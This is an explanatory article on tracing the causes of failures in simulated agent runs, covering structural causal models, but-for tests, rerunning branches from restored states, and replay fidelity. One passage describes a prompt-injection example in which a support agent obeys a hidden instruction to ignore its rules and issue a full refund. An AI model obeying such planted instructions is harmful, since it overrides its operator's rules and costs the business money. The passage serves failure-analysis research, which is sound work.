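# Tracing the causes of a failure in an agent's simulated run

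## What a simulated run records, and what it means to ask why it failed

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives observations and responds with actions to get something done. Its environment is whatever it acts on. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning (by rewards over many attempts), the environment may be a small grid of tiles or a physics model of a factory floor. For a language-model agent, it may be a computer with files, a browser and a command line, which the model operates by writing text. A run is one complete sequence of observations and actions, ending in an outcome. Papers also call it a trajectory, a trace or a rollout.

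Some runs end in failure, such as a robot hitting somebody or a coding agent deleting the wrong folder. The people who built the agent, or who have to approve it, then want to work backwards to the cause. Aircraft accident investigators do the same, but they have only one crash and its debris. If the run took place in a simulator, a program that imitates the agent's environment, the investigator can stop it, change something and start it again.

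### What it takes to resume a run

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, describe one time step of such a system with four equations. Write w for the condition of the world, m for the agent's memory, o for what it observes and a for what it does. Then, with the functions renamed:

```
wₜ = f(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)     the world changes
oₜ = g(wₜ, ω)             the agent observes part of it
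mₜ = h(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)       its memory takes in the observation
aₜ = k(mₜ, ω)             it acts on its memory
```

The letter ω stands for the random seed, the number a program uses to generate everything in it that looks random. Together, the seed and the starting point completely determine the rest of the run.

An ordinary log records the o's and a's, which is enough to read what the agent did but not to resume the run, because w, m and ω are missing. A run's state is everything needed to continue it: the environment, any running processes, the position of each random-number stream, and what the agent remembers. For a language-model agent, the memory is mostly the text in the model's context plus any notes it has saved, and the environment can include half-finished programs that don't appear in the transcript.

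### One collision, or collisions in general

In an invented example, a warehouse robot has to fetch a box. It takes the short aisle with probability 0.8 and the long one otherwise. The short aisle's floor is wet with probability 0.3. The robot cannot see whether the floor is wet, and it drives fast with probability 0.5 in either aisle. It hits a worker only if it is in the short aisle, the floor there is wet and it is driving fast. In the run under investigation, all three conditions hold and the robot hits the worker.

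"Why did the robot hit a worker?" can be a question about what caused this collision or about what makes such robots collide. Philosophers call the first a question of token causation (also actual or singular causation) and the second a question of type causation. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives "The drought caused the famine" as an example of a token claim and "Drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of a type claim.

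A factor can cause an outcome in general but play no part in a particular case. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Low scores cause rejections at this bank. But Alice, a woman with a low score, was rejected before anyone looked at it, so her score played no part in her rejection. A statistician with the bank's full records could establish that low scores cause rejections and still wrongly conclude that Alice's score caused hers.

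People also confuse this distinction with one about time. The statistician Philip Dawid contrasted questions about "the effects of causes", which look forward from an action, with questions about "the causes of effects", which look back from a result. Token questions usually look back. But *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) points out that a forward-looking question can also concern a single individual, as when a doctor asks what a drug will do for one patient. Similarly, the question of what this robot will do on tomorrow's floor concerns a single case, even though there is no failure yet to explain.

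### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three kinds, and the robot supplies an example of each.

- Association: among the logged runs that ended in a collision, how often was the floor wet? (Always.)
- Intervention: if someone wetted the short aisle's floor before every run, how often would the robot hit a worker? (In 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of runs.)
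- Counterfactual: this run ended in a collision; would it have done so had the robot driven slowly? (No.)

An intervention sets a variable from outside, and the notation do(X = x) distinguishes this from observing that X = x. In this example, observing a collision raises the probability of a wet floor from 0.3 to 1, but staging one by pushing the robot into a dummy leaves the probability at 0.3, because collisions don't make floors wet.

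In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), the three kinds of question form a hierarchy in which each level requires stricter assumptions. Questions about association need only observed data. Questions about intervention need a model whose arrows represent causes, not just correlations. Counterfactual questions need the underlying deterministic relationships, because they combine an observation of what happened with a change to it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) adds that interventional questions typically look ahead, whereas counterfactual ones consider alternatives to events that have already occurred. Asking why a particular run failed is therefore a counterfactual question, and its assumptions need more scrutiny than those behind a table of success rates.

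Probabilities are not enough at that step. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that even a model of the environment that gives the exact chance of every next state after every action provides no way to infer which next state would have followed in this run had the agent acted otherwise. This is because the model's probabilities describe a new random draw rather than the one that already happened. They therefore rewrite the probabilities as deterministic functions with separate random inputs.

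### The robot as a structural causal model

A set of such functions is a structural causal model. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, divides the model's variables into endogenous variables, which get their values from equations in the model, and exogenous variables, which get theirs from outside it. In a simulated run, the exogenous variables are the random inputs. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

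Let S = 1 mean that the robot takes the short aisle, W = 1 that the aisle's floor is wet (whether or not the robot goes there), F = 1 that the robot drives fast, and C = 1 that it hits the worker. The luck consists of three independent numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

```
S = 1 if U₁ < 0.8, otherwise 0
W = 1 if U₂ < 0.3, otherwise 0
F = 1 if U₃ < 0.5, otherwise 0
C = S × W × F
```

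Across the whole population of runs, the chance of a collision is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, or about one run in eight. In a particular run, U₁, U₂ and U₃ have fixed values, so the equations determine a single course of events, including whether C is 0 or 1.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026), in *From Type to Token*, accept that a structural causal model can represent an individual case in this way, but object that in practice the individual appears only as an anonymous draw to be averaged over. The objection is fair for medicine, where nobody can observe a patient's random inputs. It has less force for a simulated run if someone saved the random seed.

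### But for this, would it have happened?

The oldest test for a token cause comes from the law: an event caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred but for the event. Halpern's formal version has two conditions. The event X = x and the outcome must both have actually happened, and for some other value x′, do(X = x′) must prevent the outcome with the luck unchanged.

In the observed run S, W and F all equal 1, so C = 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Under do(S = 0) the robot takes the long aisle and C = 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. Under do(W = 0) the floor is dry and C = 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. Under do(F = 0) the robot drives slowly and C = 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. (The log does not reveal the three random numbers, only that they fell below 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. Here that is enough, because any numbers in those ranges give the same answers.)

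So each of the three facts is a but-for cause of the collision. That is correct, but it is little help to someone who has to decide what to fix first.

We can try to break the tie with averages. The next table compares the average result of forcing each variable to its bad value in every run with the average result of forcing it to its good value.

| Forced contrast | Collision probability over all runs | Collision in the observed run |
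|---|---|---|
| Short aisle instead of long | 0.15 instead of 0 | yes instead of no |
| Wet floor instead of dry | 0.40 instead of 0 | yes instead of no |
| Fast instead of slow | 0.24 instead of 0 | yes instead of no |

The middle column ranks the wet floor first, but this ranking answers the type question. The floor comes first because the robot so often meets the other two conditions, and how often it does so in other runs is irrelevant to a run in which it did. The effect of 0.24 is also an average across runs, not the effect in any one of them. In 24% of runs the choice between fast and slow determines whether there is a collision, and in the rest it makes no difference.

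The ranking is also fragile because it depends on what each good value is compared with. If each is compared with the robot's present habits instead of the forced bad value, the three tie again, because always taking the long aisle, always drying the floor and always driving slowly would each bring 0.12 down to 0.

Philosophers call this problem causal selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with flowers that die while their owner is on holiday. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, yet people blame the gardener. One explanation is that people pick out the departure from what is normal or expected. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory made counterfactuals central to the subject, held that both omissions are causes but that the Queen's is not worth mentioning. In the warehouse,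 most people would probably name the floor as the cause if there were a rule that staff must dry spills within ten minutes, and the driving if there were a speed limit. Neither rule is in the equations, so an analyst who wants such a judgement has to supply the norm and should say so.

The choice of model also determines which facts can be causes. The worker would have been safe had he stayed at home, or had the robot's battery been flat, but the model has no variable for either. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, regard this dependence as a feature, since it moves the dispute to whether the model represents the right aspects of the world. That seems right, though it makes the result depend heavily on whoever chooses the variables. The but-for test is also weak when there are backup causes, as when two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would have broken it. The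 formal definitions of actual cause are mostly attempts to fix this weakness.

### What an analyst needs before starting

With a simulator, someone can run a counterfactual as well as calculate it. Déletang and colleagues describe resetting the system to the desired state, making the change, and letting the agent and environment continue. They say this is impossible when no realistic simulation exists or when the owner of a proprietary system restricts its use. The second-best method is to calculate the counterfactual. In their example, there are two rooms, each holding a red and a green pill, and one room's gate is opened at random. An unknown agent takes the red pill, and they calculate whether it would have done the same had the other gate been open. They trained one agent to prefer each colour, assumed that the unknown agent was one of these two types, and put the probability at 0.992.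 The result depends on that assumption, and they say no experiment can verify a counterfactual of this sort.

When a simulator is available, the analyst first needs a state that can be restored. Restoring it also determines how to interpret a counterfactual such as "if the robot had driven slowly", because everything before the change stays as it was. Lewis likewise held the past fixed up to about the moment of the change when judging causes. He excluded what he called backtracking, such as arguing that if the robot had driven slowly, it must have been a quiet day, so no worker would have been in the aisle.

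The second is a measurable outcome, defined at a suitable level of detail. It should be "the robot touched a person during this task" rather than "the robot touched a person at 14:03:07", because including the exact time would make anything that delayed the robot by a second a cause of the collision. Lewis resisted defining events very narrowly for the same reason. A poison may kill more slowly on a full stomach, and if a slower death counts as a different death, then eating dinner becomes one of its causes.

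The last is a stated alternative. Some philosophers hold that a causal claim always has the form "this rather than that". In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, smoking a pack a day rather than not at all caused Paul's lung cancer, but it sounds wrong to say that smoking a pack rather than two packs did. The robot has only two speeds, so "fast" can only mean fast rather than slow. A language-model agent that issued a destructive command could have issued a narrower one, asked its user a question, or stopped. Those alternatives may lead to different endings, and the phrase "had it not issued that command" does not specify which one to run.

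## Rewinding the simulator and running it again

The experiment requires a state to restore, an outcome to measure and an alternative to try. The analyst restores the run to a point before the failure, changes one thing, and lets the agent and its environment continue to the end. The analyst repeats this as often as the randomness in the continuation requires, then does the same without the change and compares the two sets of outcomes.

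Each of these continuations is a branch. Some branches should be run with nothing changed, because the original run shows the result of only one draw of luck. Suppose an analyst restores the warehouse robot to the state just after it has turned into the short aisle with the wet floor, before it has chosen a speed. If the robot chooses its speed afresh in 20 unchanged branches, about 10 end in a collision. (With so few branches, anything from 6 to 14 would be unremarkable.) Giving the worker a vest of a different colour also leads to about 10 collisions in 20, because the robot drives fast half the time whatever the worker is wearing. Without the unchanged branches, the analyst could compare this result only with the recorded run, which ended in a collision, and the new vest would seem to have halved the danger. Forcing the slow speed or drying the floor gives no collisions in 20 branches.

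An unchanged branch can reuse the recorded run's random draws, provided the saved state includes the random-number streams. It should then end in the same collision every time. If it doesn't, the saved state is missing something, and the changed branches are unreliable too.

### Two experiments in mazes

Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind turned rewinding and rerunning a simulator into a method for studying agents without looking inside them. Because the seed fixes all the randomness, the simulator can rewind a run to any step and repeat it exactly. Changing the seed at the first step gives a new run. Changing the state at the second step while keeping the seed gives a branch that shares its first step with the original. Many such changes give a tree of branches.

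The analyst then picks a few variables that summarise a run, such as which end of a corridor the agent reached, and draws arrows between them for the suspected causal links. They estimate the probabilities by counting branches. Some changes force a transition that the system would never make by itself, such as a tile of lava appearing beside the agent. Ordinary runs contain no data about what happens next, so the analyst has to run separate branches from that point. The analyst can use the finished causal model to calculate answers to questions about interventions, and Déletang and colleagues advise checking those answers in the simulator.

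The grass-sand experiment uses a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the ordinary mazes each floor type always goes with the same pill position. Agent A trained only on these mazes, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and position. Both agents find the pill almost every time. The analysts then moved the pill at random without changing the floor.

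| Probability that the agent goes to the pill's end | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, ordinary mazes | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the left, placed there by the analyst | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right, ordinary mazes | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right, placed there by the analyst | 0.473 | 0.996 |

Agent A was following the floor. When the analysts set the floor type instead, agent A's choice of end followed it in 0.996 of cases for one floor and 0.987 for the other, while agent B's choices split about evenly. The arithmetic behind the table shows why observation could not reveal this:

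```
ordinary mazes:   P(left | pill left)     = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor | pill left)
pill moved:       P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)
```

Both sums run over the two floor types. In ordinary mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the first sum has only one term, and agent A does well in it. In the second sum, each floor has a weight of about one half. Agent A succeeds on one floor and fails on the other, so the result is close to 0.5. Computing the second sum also requires knowing what the agent does when the floor and the pill's position don't follow the usual pairing. Ordinary mazes never include those cases, so someone had to create them.

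(Agent B's 0.996 is probably a perfect score. The estimates start from a flat prior, which counts as one imaginary run to each end. If 1,000 runs divide evenly over four combinations, an agent that makes no mistake in its 250 runs of one combination gets 251/252, or 0.996.)

The floor-memory experiment tests where an agent keeps what it has to remember. A grass or sand tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates which end holds the reward. The agent can see only one tile around itself, so it can no longer see the cue when it has to turn. An agent with internal memory and an agent without it both reached the correct end in at least 0.977 of cases. Déletang and colleagues then let each agent pass the cue and, after three steps, pushed it to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still reached the reward with probability 0.996. The agent without memory reached it with probability 0.107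 after one cue and 0.004 after the other. It had been walking along the wall on the reward's side and relying on its position to keep track of the cue, so it lost that information when it was pushed.

The push was a but-for cause of the failure. The lack of a memory was also a cause, since the other agent recovered from the same push, and it is the one a developer can address. Someone who had only the log of such a failure would see a push followed by a wrong turn and might blame the push alone.

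Both experiments are easier than a real investigation. The researchers planted the faults, and the mazes are tiny. Déletang and colleagues spotted the misleading feature, the floor, by eye, but admit that an analyst cannot generally expect to do so. They describe the work as labour-intensive and give no confidence intervals. The results also describe how each agent tends to behave. To explain one failed run of agent A, an analyst would restore that run's first state, swap in the other floor and see where the agent goes.

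### Five ways to change a language-model agent's run

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool that applies the same idea to language-model agents. His example is a customer-support agent that receives a message containing the hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. At any step, the tool can make one of five changes:

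- Redraw the decision, by asking the same model again with nothing altered.
- Force an action, for instance making the agent ask a supervisor instead of issuing the refund.
- Replace an observation, for instance having the order lookup return an order too old for a refund.
- Edit the history, for instance deleting the hidden instruction from the customer's message.
- Swap the policy, so that a different model takes over from that step.

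Redrawing a decision from an unchanged context measures how much the outcome depended on chance at that point. If the agent issues the refund in 19 of 20 redraws, chance had little to do with it. But the agent also redraws every later decision, so a harmless early step can appear to matter only because restarting there gives the later step that caused the failure another chance to go well.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, changed observations on a large scale. Their agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. They deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, kept the logged run up to that point and reran the rest, which gave 23,322 comparisons after exclusions. One question asked for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage gave her name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. That passage alone could not answer the question,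 but the agent needed the name for its next search. By their measure, 36% of the documents were useless on their own but helped the agent in this way.

That figure may be too high. The measure counts a document as helpful if the rerun without it went worse on balance, judged by the final answer, the next search and the number of turns. But the average answer was very slightly better after a deletion than before it. That would be expected if many of the differences came from the agent reacting to any change in its text. Deleting a clearly irrelevant document would show how large that reaction is.

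*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of history edit, including such a control. Suppose a coding agent misreads a configuration file early on, and the run fails an hour later. A healed history corrects the misreading in the text the agent sees. A provenance swap leaves the text of the mistake unchanged but attributes it to another source, such as the user, a tool or a previous agent. A placebo replaces the history with harmless text of the same length and number of turns, to test whether the agent failed only because its context was long. A counterfactual injection inserts a mistake into a run that had none.

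All four have precedents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and other sources, such as the user or a tool. Depending on the source, the rate at which models openly corrected the claims differed by 23 to 93 percentage points. The apparent source of a mistake can therefore matter as much as the mistake itself. However, the experiment used single claims in short mathematics and logic problems, and it measured how often models corrected the claims, not whether they completed tasks.

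Editing the history changes what the agent reads but leaves the world it acts on unchanged. If the agent deleted a folder because it misread something, correcting the text does not bring the folder back, and a corrected history with a missing folder may be a state that no real run could reach. The comparison then measures only the effect of what the agent was shown. To measure the whole effect of the misreading, the branch has to start before it. The damage to the world can be considerable. In ChainSWE, another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents working through a series of bugs in the same software fixed 58.9% when each stage started from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they had to continue from the code left by earlier stages.

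### Copies that agree with each other but not with the run

All of this assumes that the restored state matches the state the agent was in. An analyst can restore a state by loading a saved snapshot or by replaying the recorded actions from the beginning. Either method can go wrong without producing an error message.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested snapshots in AgentCE-Bench, a set of tool-using tasks. A fixed script that knew the right answers, not a language model, continued each run from 24 chosen states. Tool calls failed at random, with a probability of 0.05 or 0.20, and the script retried each failed call. The researchers used a hash, a short fingerprint of all the saved data, to confirm that the restored copies were identical to the last byte. They then compared the continuations.

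| Comparison | States that differed, failure rate 0.05 | States that differed, failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions, against the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot with the same seed, against the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with the same seed, against each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
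| Restored snapshot with the stream's position, against the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The only thing missing from the snapshots was the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers. The seed determines this whole sequence in advance, and the run had already used part of it by the time of the snapshot. A copy restored in a newly seeded process therefore started again from the beginning of the sequence.

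The same thing can happen to the warehouse robot. Suppose its recorded run drew 0.62 for the aisle, 0.21 for the floor and 0.35 for the speed, which gave the short aisle, a wet floor and fast driving. An analyst saves the state just before the robot chooses its speed and loads it into a new process with the same seed. The new process draws 0.62 first, and the robot uses it for its speed. Because 0.62 is above 0.5, the robot drives slowly and the worker is safe. Five copies of the snapshot would all drive slowly, even though the robot drove fast in the recorded run.

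Comparing copies with each other therefore misses the fault, because all of them share it. Finding it requires comparing a copy with the live run, or with a state rebuilt separately by repeating the recorded actions. Saving the position of the random stream with each snapshot and restoring it before continuing fixed the fault, and all 24 states then matched at both failure rates. The hash itself worked, and it flagged all 45 of the single-field changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp made to saved snapshots as a test. It could not flag the missing stream position because the snapshots had never included it.

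The 9 at the lower failure rate is also weak evidence that the restored copies kept the live run's luck. A continuation there had about seven tool calls, and all seven succeed about 70% of the time, so two runs with unrelated luck would often match by accident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculate that unrelated luck would produce differences in about 45% of states at the lower rate and 84% at the higher one, close to the 38% and 83% they observed. For practical purposes, the restored copies had lost the live run's luck.

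These differences never changed a final grade, because the script retried until it succeeded. Comparing only the outcomes would therefore have made the replay look perfect. The experiment did not measure whether such differences would change a real model's behaviour. They probably would sometimes, since a model that receives an error message may try a different approach instead of repeating the call.

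### Repeating the recorded actions

Repeating the recorded actions passed that test, but it doesn't always reproduce the original run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps such as messaging, music and payments. They accepted a replay only if the printed output, database changes and grader's verdict all matched the record, twice. Of the 71 runs, 42 passed when they set the random seed once at the start, as the original settings specified, and 68 passed when they reset the random generator before every step.

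The main cause was logging in. Each login produces a token, or temporary pass, with a random expiry time. All 41 runs with at most one login request passed in both cases. Of the 30 runs with more than one, 1 passed under the declared settings and 27 passed with the repeated resets.

Of the 29 rejected replays, 25 first differed from the recording in the text about when a token expired. When Liu and Lu let the recorded code keep running despite the difference, 24 of these reached the recorded database changes and verdict, and the other did not finish in time. The other four rejected replays printed the right output but had different data in their databases. If only the databases and the verdict have to match, the gap between the two settings shrinks from 26 runs to 4.

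A replay can pass every check and still differ in state that the checks don't examine. Liu and Lu took one run that both settings had reproduced, down to the contents of the database tables, and added a single request for a password-reset code. Both versions gave the same reply, but they stored different codes because their random streams were at different positions. Setting both streams to the same position removed the difference. In another test on this run, the added code logged out and then tried to use an earlier token. The token still worked in one version, and the agent's account gained a playlist entry, but in the other version logging out had cancelled the token and the request failed. The program kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so a comparison of databases would not find it.

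How much of the restored state an analyst has to check depends on what the branch will do. A state that would give misleading results in a branch that logs out may still be safe for one that only reads messages.

Verifying a rerun requires checking the resulting state, not just the actions. Min and colleagues, whose work Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, rebuilt 590 AppWorld states by repeating recorded code, and used a hash to confirm that the code was the same each time. A matching hash doesn't establish that the code had the same effect. Restoring files can also fail. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved AppWorld database files back into place, the program kept using the old databases in its memory and reported no error.

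In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) study coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that a correct fix must pass. For each run, they start a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computer environment), repeat the recorded commands in order, and after each one compare the output and changed files with the record. They use 26 rules, set in advance, to ignore differences that cannot matter, such as timestamps and memory addresses. They discard a run at the first real mismatch, which left 70 of 94 runs.

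Discarding runs that don't replay is more honest than patching them, but it changes which failures get studied. Only 4 of Liu and Lu's 24 runs of 20 steps or more passed under the declared settings. An analyst who kept only the runs that replayed would learn mostly about failures in short runs, but long runs are the hardest to diagnose by reading.

### Models and tools that the analyst does not control

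The model is another source of variation. A language model produces a probability for each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable word, so the same input should give the same output, but with hosted models it often doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Shah explains that the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the provider is processing. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the model picks, and everything the agent does afterwards may differ.

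Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model at temperature 1. None of the four comparable pairs of responses matched, whereas all 34 calls matched on a system they ran themselves. The hosted sample is tiny, and they could not rule out that the provider ignored the seed. Shah likewise found that a locally run model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

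An analyst can restore an earlier state even if the model's outputs vary between runs. Up to the branching point, the simulator can replay the model's original actions without calling the model. After that point, the model has to respond to something new, so its outputs can vary again. The analyst cannot reproduce the same random choices there, but can run more branches.

Tools that act on the outside world are harder to rewind. A simulator can restore its own database, but it cannot take back an email or a bank transfer, and a hundred branches might send a hundred emails. Shah puts such tools out of scope and uses imitations. Shen and colleagues run their agents without a network connection. Another option is to replay recorded responses, but these only cover requests that the original agent made. If a branch searches for something else, someone has to supply a new response, and the result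 of the experiment then depends partly on how good that response is.

### How exact the replay has to be

A question about this particular collision needs exact replay, because everything the change does not affect has to stay the same, including random events. For a question about how often robots in this position hit someone, the restored state only has to give the same odds as the original, and the random events can differ between branches.

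Questions about how often something happens are easier to investigate with a hosted model, but answering them takes many more branches. To distinguish a failure rate of 0.5 from one of 0.4 by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), an analyst needs about 385 branches with the change and 385 without. Using the same random draws in changed and unchanged branches can reduce these numbers considerably, but Shah notes that this is hard to do with language models once the two branches contain different text.

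A moderate amount of noise in the replay may be tolerable when only averages matter. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a way of training coding agents on comparisons with replayed alternatives. To test the effect of noise, the researchers replaced the output of some replayed steps with output from other reruns of the same step. With 0%, 5% and 10% of steps disturbed, the trained agents solved 36.2%, 35.6% and 34.8% of 500 tasks at the first attempt. Averaging over two alternatives instead of one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences could partly be chance. Averaging also helps only against errors that go in both directions, so it would not have helped with the restored snapshots that all began at the wrong place in the random sequence.

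Researchers also need to check that a replayed run is as likely to succeed as an ordinary one. Shen and colleagues restarted their agent from the very beginning of five tasks and found no significant difference in success from ordinary runs. But each comparison had only eight runs on each side, too few for a standard test to distinguish four successes from eight, so the check would catch little besides a badly broken replay.

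Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Anyone making such a claim should continue the same agent from a restored state with that thing removed, replaced or attributed to someone else. Alternatively, they can use a less demanding estimation method that has proved accurate on cases where someone did run the experiment. Either way, the claim should come with a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between the restored system and a separate, unedited reference run. For a claim about one course of events, the certificate must show exact agreement when both runs use the same random draws. For a claim about probabilities, it must show that the success rates of restored and live runs differ by less than a margin fixed in advance.

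Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at several existing methods that restart agents mid-run, including Shah's, and found none that reports such a measurement. Shah's tool is designed to measure how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions, but his paper gives no figure for it. The standard is so far only a proposal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that their own snapshot test does not apply it, because the test involved no model whose behaviour needed explaining. They have also designed, but not run, a larger experiment to compare healed, re-attributed and placebo histories on 288 restored states. They estimate that it could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 to 10 percentage points.

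## Asking what would have happened with the same luck

About half of the branches in which the worker wore a different vest ended in a collision. That result describes robots in this position in general, so it doesn't tell us whether this worker would have escaped in a different vest. A counterfactual about a particular run changes one thing and keeps the run's actual luck fixed. The vest affects nothing in the model, so with the same luck, the robot would still have driven fast and hit him.

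### Infer, change, recompute

Pearl's method for calculating such an answer has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the luck: use whatever the log records to narrow down the random inputs.
2. Make the change: replace an equation with a constant, as in any intervention.
3. Recompute: solve the equations again with the inferred luck.

The but-for tests on the robot's collision already followed these steps. The inference was easy there, because the robot can collide only if it takes the short aisle, the floor is wet and it drives fast.

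The inference is less complete in other runs. Suppose that on another day the robot takes the short aisle and hits nobody, and the log records neither its speed nor the floor. Would it have hit the worker if it had driven fast? In a new run down the short aisle at high speed, the chance of a collision is 0.3, the chance of a wet floor. But the safe outcome is evidence about the floor on that day. The floor can only have been wet if the robot was driving slowly:

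```
P(wet | short aisle, no collision) = P(wet) × P(slow) / P(no collision | short aisle)
                                   = 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.85
                                   ≈ 0.18
```

Driving fast would have caused a collision only if the floor was wet, so the answer for this run is 0.18. Without the inference, the answer would have been 0.30.

In larger models, nobody can work out the possible luck by hand. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, draw many samples of luck that fit the record, calculate the answer for each, and average the results. They tested the method on card games played by teams of agents. When the record gave too little information about the luck, the average could be wrong even with unlimited computing time.

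### Using the same seed

If the simulator saved its random draws, the analyst can make the change and rerun the program with the same seed to see what happens, without having to infer the luck. This works as long as each random number still serves the same purpose as before.

Suppose the robot's program takes all its random numbers from one sequence. In the recorded run, it used 0.62 for the aisle, 0.21 for the floor and 0.35 for the speed. It used the next number, 0.91, to decide whether a second worker would step out at the far end of the aisle. He steps out only if the number is below 0.4, so he didn't. The analyst now forces the slow speed. The program no longer has to choose a speed, so it skips that draw and uses 0.35 for the second worker, who steps out. This happens only because the numbers shifted by one place, but the analyst could wrongly conclude that driving slowly caused it.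 Restoring the random stream at its correct position, which fixed the snapshots in the previous section, doesn't help here because the shift happens after the restored point.

In the equations that Triantafyllou and colleagues use, each quantity at each time step has its own random input: one for the next state of the world, one for the observation, and one for each agent's action. A program can do the same by computing every random number from the seed plus a label, such as "second worker, step 4". Skipping one draw then leaves the others unchanged. Someone still has to choose the labels, and the choice can matter. If the slow robot reaches the far end at step 9 instead of step 4, the labels determine whether it meets the worker drawn for step 9 or the one drawn for its arrival.

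Once the draws in the rerun match those in the original run, the rerun gives the correct answer about the program, but maybe not about a real warehouse that the program imitates. Two programs can match the warehouse in every frequency that anyone could measure and still give different answers about what would have happened in a single run.

### One collision and three answers

To see how this can happen, change the example so that chance decides the collision itself. The robot is in the short aisle and the floor is wet. At high speed it hits the worker with probability 0.3, and at low speed with probability 0.1. In the recorded run it drove fast and hit him. We want the probability that driving slowly would have avoided the collision, which Pearl calls the probability of necessity:

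```
P(slow would have avoided it | hit at high speed)
    = 1 − P(hit at both speeds) / P(hit at high speed)
    = 1 − P(hit at both speeds) / 0.3
```

"Hit at both speeds" means that the luck was such that the worker would have been in trouble at either speed. Its probability depends on how the draw for high speed is linked to the draw for low speed. There are many possible links, including these:

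- **The same number for both speeds.** Draw U between 0 and 1. The fast robot hits the worker if U is below 0.3 and the slow robot if U is below 0.1. Any number that produces a slow collision also produces a fast one, so the probability of a hit at both speeds is 0.1, and the answer is 1 − 0.1/0.3 = 0.67.
- **A separate number for each speed.** The probability of a hit at both speeds is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the answer is 1 − 0.03/0.3 = 0.9.
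- **Opposite ends of the same number.** The fast robot hits the worker if U is below 0.3 and the slow robot if U is above 0.9. No number does both, so the answer is 1 − 0/0.3 = 1.

The next table shows what each link implies for 1,000 typical draws of luck.

| Link | Hit at both speeds | Hit only if fast | Hit only if slow | Never hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100 | 200 | 0 | 700 |
| Separate numbers | 30 | 270 | 70 | 630 |
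| Opposite ends | 0 | 300 | 100 | 600 |

In every row, the fast robot hits the worker 300 times and the slow robot 100 times. An experiment can measure only those two totals, because a robot cannot drive down the same aisle at both speeds with the same luck. Even a million test drives would not show which of the three rows is correct.

Rewinding a simulator and drawing fresh random numbers doesn't settle the question either. If the analyst restores the moment before the collision, forces the slow speed and runs many branches, about 10% will end in a collision, which suggests an answer of 0.9. But the fresh draws are unrelated to the recorded one, so this procedure implicitly assumes separate numbers.

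Which link is more plausible can depend on what the luck represents. If it represents how close the worker was standing, the fast robot also endangers anyone the slow one would hit, so the same number should be used for both speeds. If it represents when he steps into the aisle, it may be more accurate to place the collisions for the two speeds at opposite ends of the range, because a worker who steps out early meets the fast robot and one who steps out late meets the slow one.

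The choice of link sometimes makes no practical difference. Here, all three answers are above one half, so under every link, driving slowly would probably have prevented this collision.

### Gumbel-max models

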